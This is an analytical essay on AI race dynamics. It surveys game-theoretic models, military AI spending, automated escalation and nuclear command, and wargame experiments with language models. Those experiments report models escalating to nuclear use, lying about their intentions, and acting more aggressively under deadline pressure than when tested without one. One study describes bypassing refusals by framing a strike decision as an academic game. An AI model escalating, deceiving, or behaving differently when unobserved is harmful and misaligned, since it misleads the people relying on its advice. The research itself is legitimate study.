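| Race | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two American firms | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 83% |
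| National project against a foreign rival | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| The same, after the rival halves the lead | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.17 | 83% |

Before a merger, the leading firm faces two rivals, and the American one limits its safety level more than the foreign one does. Merging the American firms removes that limit and doubles the leader's safety level. But the whole gain disappears if the foreign rival responds by working harder and halves the merged project's lead. If pooling American computing power instead raised the lead to 0.45, the project could operate at a safety level of 0.5.

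The project also has to use its lead to improve safety. In the model it always does, because being further ahead brings no benefit. A real government might prefer to stay as far ahead as possible, especially if its armed forces believe that "speed wins".

Only the trailing side's enmity enters the calculation, so it matters how the foreign rival sees the project. Suppose regulation stopped the American firms from racing each other but left them in private hands, and the foreign rival found this less threatening than a national project. If its enmity were 0.6 instead of 0.9, the leading firm could maintain a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.33 for the national project. On these assumptions, regulation would be safer than a merger. A military project would be the least safe, because a rival would probably fear it most.

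### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners. They compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The next table applies their formulas with *μ* = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
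|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, which is a reason to merge them. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams but about 1% for five.

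More surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, the winner is reckless whenever the second-best team is close behind, which happens more often. At low enmity and low *μ*, however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

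OpenAI has agreed to publish a measure of its AI systems' capability so that companies can pace themselves. In this model, publishing could backfire if it showed two hostile rivals that they were almost level. But the teams in the model can't make an agreement, and the measure is meant to help companies keep one.

### Races between states

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. Two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each state's performance is again its capability minus its safety level. A state's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)), where *d* is how far its performance exceeds its rival's and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If *d* is 0.1, the state with the higher performance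 wins 65% of the time when *m* is 6 and more than 99% of the time when *m* is 50. When *m* is extremely large, that state always wins, and the solution is the same as the one above, with the trailing side cutting its safety to (1 − *e*) times the leader's.

Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck matters less, because a small cut in safety is then more likely to change who wins. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high (above 6 in one simulation). Otherwise it is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra recklessness of states that learn they are close.

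In the model, both states choose less safety if the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, since each controls only part of the danger. That assumption seems realistic, because an AI could escape during training in either country. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it responds to its rival's carelessness.

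Their historical examples illustrate the model but don't test it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published important results. Once success looked more certain, the American project became secretive and, they argue, less careful. This fits their account of decisiveness, although the project did check whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and found this improbable. The 1950s missile race is a less convincing example, because it shows a state building too many weapons after misjudging its rival, not cutting safety. The United States wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and by 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four.

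*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, presents a related model in which states learn over time. Each state has one of three levels of technical knowledge and has a chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At the third level, a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

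In this model, a large lead can be dangerous. If a trailing state is very hostile and its older technology still has a decent chance of working, it may gamble on deploying that technology before it understands the risks. Catching up would let it get the same performance more safely. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. A state too far behind to have a chance gives up, and the danger falls. A national project might therefore be safest with a very big lead or hardly any, and most dangerous in between. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a bigger lead never reduces safety.

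Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, the two states hold back at some stages of the race if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of just over 17%. If researchers reduce that risk to just under 17%, both states always deploy it, and the total danger rises. Further improvements do reduce the danger. This problem is less likely at higher enmity, because the states already deploy despite the risk, so any improvement reduces the danger.

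### Racing for a decisive advantage

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, criticise the case for an American race to superintelligence by accepting its assumptions. People who want to race, such as Aschenbrenner, think that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. Katzke and Futerman argue that if this is true, the race is extremely dangerous for three reasons:

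- A rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before it was finished. The United States could avoid this only if the rival didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win.
- A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew very fast, since otherwise other states would catch up, and very fast growth is when control is hardest.
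- Whoever controlled the system would gain enormous power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive.

The second argument links safety and the size of the prize, which are separate in the formal models. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same rapid progress would make the prize bigger and control harder. They conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

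This is a good reply to Aschenbrenner, but it doesn't answer more modest arguments. Someone who thinks AI will give a useful but temporary advantage doesn't share the assumption that all three dangers depend on. And a government might accept all three and still think losing would be worse.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), name a slightly different set of three risks: losing to a rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They are less sure that governments understand the stakes. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's project but also less likely to guard against losing control of their own.

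Competition could affect what AI systems are designed to do, as well as how carefully developers test them. Leaders will probably want AI that serves their own interests, and states that don't seek power may lose influence to those that do. A state could follow every technical precaution and still build a system designed to dominate others. This concern applies more to state control than to private control, though a company working for an ambitious government might build the same kind of system.

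### Would a common rule work as well as a merger?

Relieving the pressure from other American companies doesn't require a merger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories after AI can automate machine-learning engineering but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan holds safety effort fixed and lets each laboratory choose how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. In the model, going slower makes the world safer mainly by giving safety researchers more time to learn.

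In Gan's main scenario, the three laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they may spend on capability research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition to match that speed. The size of the improvement depends heavily on these assumptions.

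Gan identifies two reasons for racing. Each laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, and each wants to beat the others to the commercial prize. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would address only the first reason. The second accounts for 65% of the extra risk in the main scenario, and 44% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%. Both figures average the results of removing the first reason before the second and removing it after.

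A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule for everyone, because its rivals slow only part of the way. This suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay did little to slow the industry. If every laboratory instead raised the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the risk would fall only to 54%. Gan expects the White House Accord of September 2026 not to slow the race, since it requires audits but doesn't limit speed.

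A single owner of all three laboratories would have the same reasons to slow down as separate laboratories under the common rule. The model therefore supports coordination between American developers, whether through a merger or a regulator.

### An experiment with 338 people

Models show what rational players would do, but real people may behave differently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a simple race. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or drew, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

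The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis done afterwards, so they are weaker evidence. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and the odds almost doubled for a player who was level and had just chosen Safe. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, as the title says, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. The risk in the experiment fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. The experiment gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness,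 but it can't show how a company or a government would behave.

### Can competition make developers safer?

In most of these models, safety slows a developer down, but carelessness can cause delays too. OpenAI delayed its next flagship model after the Hugging Face attack, so better containment might have left it further ahead. CNAS made a similar argument about military AI. Stafford and colleagues accept that safety and advantage sometimes go together, and claim only that serious trade-offs between them are common enough to study.

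Suppose that in the first model, each precaution also helps a team enough to offset half of what it takes off the team's score. The leader could then choose twice as much safety and still win. The two American firms would choose a safety level of 0.33 instead of 0.17, the same improvement as the merger in the first table. If every precaution helped a team's score as much as it hurt it, no team would cut safety to win. But some precautions clearly lower the score overall, such as waiting months before training a more capable model.

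Firms may also compete to look safe, as in Amodei's "race to the top". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the opposite, where one company cuts safety testing to release a product sooner and others have to match it, until all of them spend less on safety than they would like and their relative positions are roughly unchanged. Both accounts depend on companies copying each other. In the experiment, too, players became more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent chose it.

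Whether companies copy each other's safety precautions or each other's cuts probably depends on what outsiders can see. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators was public, so job applicants and politicians could compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Customers can also notice when a chatbot gives bad advice. But outsiders can't see whether a company investigated a worrying test result or how well it guards an unreleased model. Competition is therefore more likely to improve visible safety than the hidden precautions that might prevent a catastrophe. Evaluators could make more of those precautions visible. A single national project would face little of this pressure, because its customers and staff would have no American competitor to compare it with.

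### What the models leave out

The models treat each state or company as a single person who chooses a safety level. The American government was not that unified in 2026. Hegseth was in much more of a hurry than many national security practitioners. Companies also don't fully choose their safety level. The Hugging Face attack followed missed warnings, and nobody is known to have decided to accept the risk. Competition may have left people less time to investigate, but a model of deliberate choices can't show that.

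Nobody has measured the quantities in the models. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and Gan describes the numbers in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* as a scenario. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments may not agree on who is ahead. Enmity is even harder to measure, because it depends on what a rival would do if it won.

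In the first model, a merger makes the leader safer only if its lead over the foreign rival, divided by that rival's enmity, exceeds the same ratio for the domestic rival. If enmity is 0.9 for the foreign rival and 0.3 for the domestic one, the foreign lead has to be more than three times the domestic lead. Amodei's rough estimates of the two leads allow either result. If the domestic lead is one month and the foreign lead is nine, a merger would help a lot. If the domestic lead is three months and the foreign lead is still nine, a merger wouldn't help at all, even if China did nothing in response.

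## Is there an arms race in military AI, and what danger does it add?

Mathematical models of AI races assume that a race is under way. This was doubtful for military AI until recently. The usual test of an arms race is how fast military spending grows, and in 2021 spending on AI was too small to matter. American budget plans from 2026 look much more like an arms race, but there is little public evidence that China is doing the same. Rivalry can make military AI more dangerous even without an arms race, because reacting faster than the enemy gives an army an advantage, even if it leaves nobody time to check what the machines are doing.

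### Does military spending show an arms race?

In an arms race, rival states build up military capability in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. In 1979, Michael Wallace proposed a way to measure this. Military spending normally grows by 4 or 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20 to 25%, in two or more countries at once. To count as an arms race, the countries must also have roughly comparable forces and be reacting to each other rather than to pressures at home.

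Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied this test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and concluded that there was no AI arms race. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget, so doubling it would have raised total military spending by less than 1%. However, the test could miss fierce competition between two countries over a cheap technology, because their total budgets would barely change.

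Scharre still held this view in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He estimated that AI made up roughly 1% of the Pentagon's budget and described an "adoption competition" between the United States and China. In his view, the advantage goes to the army that works out how to use AI best, which may not be the one that gets it first.

Six months later, the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and related logistics in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). That was four times the $13.4 billion it had sought for autonomous systems a year earlier. Funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. But the Pentagon told Task & Purpose that the request brings all its unmanned programmes together for the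 first time, so the actual growth is smaller than those figures suggest.

A fourfold increase is far above Wallace's threshold. So is the 42% increase in the whole budget, to a requested $1.5 trillion, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). However, this money has only been requested, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that just $1 billion of the office's money was in the base budget. Many of the drones may also contain little AI.

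The evidence about China is much thinner. China's announced defence budget rose by 7.2% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race. The budget figure doesn't show how much was for AI. In 2021, Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University estimated from procurement records that the Chinese armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. Public records leave out secret purchases, and one year's estimate can't show how fast spending is growing.

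Even the worldwide totals are unreliable. The Belfer Center's study group cites an estimate that all countries spent $4.6 billion on military AI in 2022, less than the $5 billion that the United States alone supposedly spent on AI research in 2020. The two estimates must cover different things. On current evidence, the United States is planning a rapid build-up, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say whether China is matching it.

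### What armies do with AI

Budgets don't show what soldiers actually use. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) finds that AI mostly helps people do things faster and that people still do most of the fighting.

Russia and Ukraine make millions of unmanned vehicles a year, mainly small drones that a pilot flies by video. Autonomy is attractive because jamming can cut the link between drone and pilot. Some drones that lose contact can keep heading for a target the pilot has already chosen, and one Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. But many units have solved the jamming problem without AI by connecting the drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable. Every unmanned system in the war still needs at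 least one person to operate it.

AI has gone further in choosing targets. Israel has used two systems, Lavender and Gospel, to find targets in satellite images, intercepted messages and drone footage, according to the Belfer group. In the United States, an official told Steckler's sources that image recognition had raised the number of targets the Maven system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day, so Maven could apparently process targets much faster than the military could attack them. Steckler thinks this speed brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting.

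He expects the American armed forces to change slowly in peacetime. A former Army aviation officer, he points out that the Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test. A major war would remove many obstacles to change, but by then it might be too late to retrain troops or replace the Chinese parts in American drones. That gives each side a reason to prepare early, which the other side may see as a threat.

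### Better models or better use of them?

The contest to adopt AI in the military is different from the contest to build the most capable general model. In June 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported estimates that Chinese models were three to seven months behind the best American ones. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so a few months' lead in models may have little military value. China could gain an advantage on the battlefield with slightly older models if its army adopted them sooner than American forces adopted theirs.

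This limits what a national project could achieve. Merging the American developers might stop them from racing each other to build better models, but rival armed forces could still compete using existing models, even if all training stopped. However, Scharre's argument about adoption assumes that rivals can catch up. If one country built an AI system that made the other's forces useless within weeks, as Aschenbrenner fears, the race to build better models would decide the military outcome.

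The Pentagon is also requiring its suppliers to make new models deployable within 30 days of release, so if commercial competition speeds up releases, military systems will change faster too.

### Can talk of a race start one?

American officials often speak as if the race were a fact. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and reported that it aims to replace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. In May the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was willing to discuss AI safety practices "because we are in the lead". These remarks are about AI in general, so they don't show that China is building AI weapons at an abnormal rate.

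Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm even if there was no race, because such talk encourages developers to neglect safety and makes cooperation harder. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China's leaders were racing to build AGI, and that American claims about a race could become self-fulfilling.

That could happen through the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make another feel threatened. American officials say China is racing, Congress pays for more drones, and Chinese planners respond. Their response then seems to prove the officials right. Scharre gives an example from the First World War, when Germany's interest in poison gas came partly from fear of French work on it. Both sides ended up with a weapon that increased suffering without giving either much of an advantage.

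Khlaaf and Myers West are more concerned about how race talk affects safety standards. They argue that AI companies and their allies use the supposed race with China to justify putting AI into military systems before anyone has agreed how much risk is acceptable. During a real arms race, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr still proposed a firm limit on the risk from nuclear power, of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that hurried adoption could weaken the United States, because its enemies could exploit flaws that testing would have found.

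These critics' argument about standards is convincing whether or not there is a race. The claim that the race is imaginary has become harder to defend since the 2027 budget request, though the talk they object to may have contributed to that request.

### When machines react to each other

Rivalry can cause trouble even when every AI system works as its designers intended. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines made faster but worse decisions than people. An army that would prefer to keep people in charge might still give up some control because it expects to lose otherwise.

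Warships have had automatic defences against missiles since at least the 1980s. Scharre expects this kind of automation to spread over several decades until thousands of drones on each side fight along a whole front. Commanders would then be able to change the general plan but not step in at each moment.

Two automated forces can escalate a conflict even if both work as designed. Suppose each side programs its patrol drones to answer an approach by sending 20% more drones than the other side has sent, and each response takes ten seconds. If one side starts with 10 drones, the latest response will be about 30 drones after one minute, 89 after two and 266 after three. Both systems are following a reasonable defensive rule, but together they can turn a chance meeting into a battle before anyone has contacted a general.

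Something similar has happened in stock markets, where trading programs reacted to each other so quickly that prices collapsed within minutes. Exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that stop trading when prices move too fast. Warring states have no exchange to stop them, so they would have to agree on limits in advance. Ending a war could also be difficult, because even after two presidents accepted a ceasefire, their forces might continue attacking faster than the order could reach them.

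Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberwarfare, which doesn't depend on moving fuel or ammunition. Programs that adapt to a network's defences could make attacks harder to predict or stop.

AI could also prevent some wars. Better surveillance makes it harder to prepare a surprise attack, and American intelligence saw Russia getting ready to invade Ukraine in 2022. But AI is hard to count, so two governments might each believe their own drone swarms were better, and war is more likely when both sides expect to win. Scharre doesn't claim to know which effect will be larger.

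### Pressure to skip tests

Armed forces usually want reliable weapons, but they accept accidents as part of the job. Between 2006 and 2020, more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces.

Deadlines can lead developers to skip safety tests, as happened with the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow problem but ran only 33 because they were short of time. In April 2000 the same problem caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No foreign rival set that deadline, so ending an arms race wouldn't remove all such pressure, but fear of a rival would add to it. Managers can't always tell which tests they can safely skip, particularly with AI systems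 that fail in unfamiliar ways.

### AI in nuclear warning and command

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These statements do not rule out using AI to assess whether an attack is coming and to suggest how to respond.

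In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real attack would be so small, and he correctly treated it as a false alarm. Scharre wonders what an AI system would have done. It would have had no examples to learn from, because there has never been a surprise nuclear attack, and engineers couldn't have tested it under real conditions.

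A system that works properly can also produce wrong results if its data is poor. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built VRYAN, a computer system that used signs such as growing stocks in blood banks to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack. KGB agents filled the system with worthless information because their superiors judged them by how much they reported.

Even with a very accurate system, most alarms would be false. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in 100,000, or about once in 270 years. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. When it raises an alarm, there is about a 9% chance that an attack is happening. A leader could look for other evidence, but might have only minutes to find it before missiles arrive.

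Governments may also see an advantage in giving up control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites research suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more believable when an automated system backs it, because people have less chance to change their minds. A state that automated its threat to deter a rival could therefore make an accidental war more likely.

### Language models as national leaders

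Several researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. Each copy could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, sometimes escalated suddenly, and most did so even in a scenario that began without a conflict. The models built up arms against each other and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and the experiment had no human players for comparison.

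*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a wargame. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon, then had to respond after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating a team's discussion. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine.

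All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. When the researchers added the President's priorities to the instructions, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, even though these priorities included avoiding escalation.

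Payne tested newer models in 21 games between two imaginary nuclear powers. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie. Nuclear actions had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
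|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% of games | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14%, both times by accident |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7%, by choice |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Neither side ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

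GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war. Someone who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it was cautious. Payne suspects that its safety training discourages escalation but doesn't prevent it under enough pressure, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI.

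The rules of Payne's game explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so escalation was often a good strategy. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios.

Jensen and colleagues found much less nuclear use with a different method. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording, and asked eight models each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, and most of these were threats. The highest rate of actual nuclear use was 1.9%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was also the model most likely to choose no escalation.

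The gap between the two studies is smaller than it looks, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players deciding each turn. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, 46% of games would include nuclear use at least once. A low rate on a single question can thus understate the risk in a long crisis.

### What do these experiments say about real command systems?

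No government is known to be planning to let a language model decide on nuclear war. A real president has advisers, can telephone the enemy, may be afraid of dying, and gives orders through people who might refuse them. The simulations leave out most of this, so their rates of nuclear use can't predict how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. Human players in a wargame aren't in real danger either, so comparing models with human experts, as Lamparth's study does, is more informative than a model's score alone.

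The experiments are more useful for judging models as advisers. All five answers agreed on only 43% of Jensen's escalation questions, so an officer who asked once could easily get advice that the same model would not repeat. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

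A model's refusals offer limited protection. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. Military planners often discuss such decisions in exercises, so they might get past a refusal without trying to.

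None of this shows how much a commander would rely on the advice. To find out, researchers could give teams of officers the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, and compare their decisions. They should also vary how long the officers have to decide.

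## Why might a state feel unable to back out?

A government can believe that an AI race is dangerous and still expect to be worse off if it leaves. Its rival may carry on in secret, and by the time the government finds out, it may be too late to catch up. Political scientists have studied this problem since the early nuclear age. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about whether states face this problem or only think they do.

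### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, which he traced to the lack of any higher authority that could protect states from each other. Each state has to prepare for the worst, so all of them can end up spending more without becoming safer, even if none wants a war.

In 1978 Robert Jervis explained why the security dilemma is worse at some times than at others. It is mild if defending is easier than attacking and rivals can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A country that builds fortresses doesn't frighten its neighbours much, because fortresses can't be used to invade them. The dilemma is worst when attackers have the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look the same.

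AI does badly on the second test because the same model can serve defence and attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software, so that engineers can fix them, can find the same flaws in a rival's. The first test, whether attackers have the advantage over defenders, has no clear answer yet. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect AI to favour attackers, for example by helping them design biological weapons or find missile submarines, and others who think countermeasures would work.

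### Building or holding back

A simple game shows when fear of a rival is enough to keep a race going. Two states each choose whether to build a dangerous AI system or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, with higher numbers being better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Build | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to build advanced AI, and a higher score means a better outcome for that state. If its rival holds back, a state scores 5 by building and 4 by holding back. If its rival builds, it scores 2 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better either way, so both states build and score 2, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither state can rely on the other's promise to hold back by itself, because each gains by breaking it.

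Now suppose building alone is worth only 3, perhaps because the winner might lose control of its own system. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same. If the rival has a probability *p* of holding back, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both states would prefer that neither builds, but neither will risk holding back unless it trusts the other to do the same.

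Verification can reduce the trust states need. If early warning lets a state limit the damage from a rival's cheating, the payoff from holding back alone might rise from 0 to 1. The threshold then falls from two-thirds to one half. A country could also raise this payoff without inspecting its rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States become more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military AI, however fast AI develops. The paper doesn't propose holding back, but a country that could survive coming second would have less to fear from holding back.

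Early warning of this kind doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because building still yields more whether the other side holds back (5 against 4) or builds (2 against 1). Verification also has to make cheating less rewarding. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats early enough for the other side to start building and catch up. A state that tries to build alone then gets 5 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 3.5. That is less than the 4 it gets if both sides hold back, so the game becomes a stag hunt.

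### What decides which game it is?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by RAND Corporation researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon, compares the benefit of winning the race with the danger of hurrying. In the paper's model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Each chooses a normal pace or a faster one that neglects safety. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one hurries, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either hurries, both lose *c*, which represents risks such as war or loss of control.

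Hurrying alone therefore brings a country an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, both can safely keep to the normal pace as long as each expects the other to. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, the gain is 2. With a shared cost of 1, both countries hurry. With a shared cost of 3, a country should keep to the normal pace if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will.

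When the race lasts many rounds, the returns before AGI arrives also matter. Suppose the cost is 1 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Two countries that stick to one pace throughout will both choose the normal pace if it earns each of them at least 0.11 a year more than being the only one to hurry. If the yearly chance is 50%, the normal pace has to earn at least 1 a year more. Governments that expect AGI soon will therefore find it harder to keep up restraint. Restraint is also unlikely if hurrying earns more in the meantime, as it may well for companies selling the newest models.

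*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates how likely a catastrophe must be before states would rather stop together. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and *q* the chance that it does. Building alone has an expected value of (1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D*, and a joint halt has a value of 0, so the halt is better when *q* is more than *W* / (*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

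The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, whom it quotes as saying that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence and using it may be the same act. A country that had kept its promise not to build one would have nothing to retaliate with.

The essay argues that fear of losing never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because the payoff from losing doesn't appear in the formula that separates the two. This is correct, but the more a state fears losing, the surer it must be that its rival will hold back before it does the same. Suppose winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth -9 and the probability of catastrophe is 20%. If losing to a rival is worth -1, a state should hold back when it is more than 44% sure the rival will. If losing is worth -5,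 it has to be 71% sure. Leaders who fear defeat can therefore agree that a joint halt would be best and still refuse to go first.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding catastrophic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. But no one has measured the payoffs in these models, so they only show which beliefs would make racing reasonable.

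### What officials say

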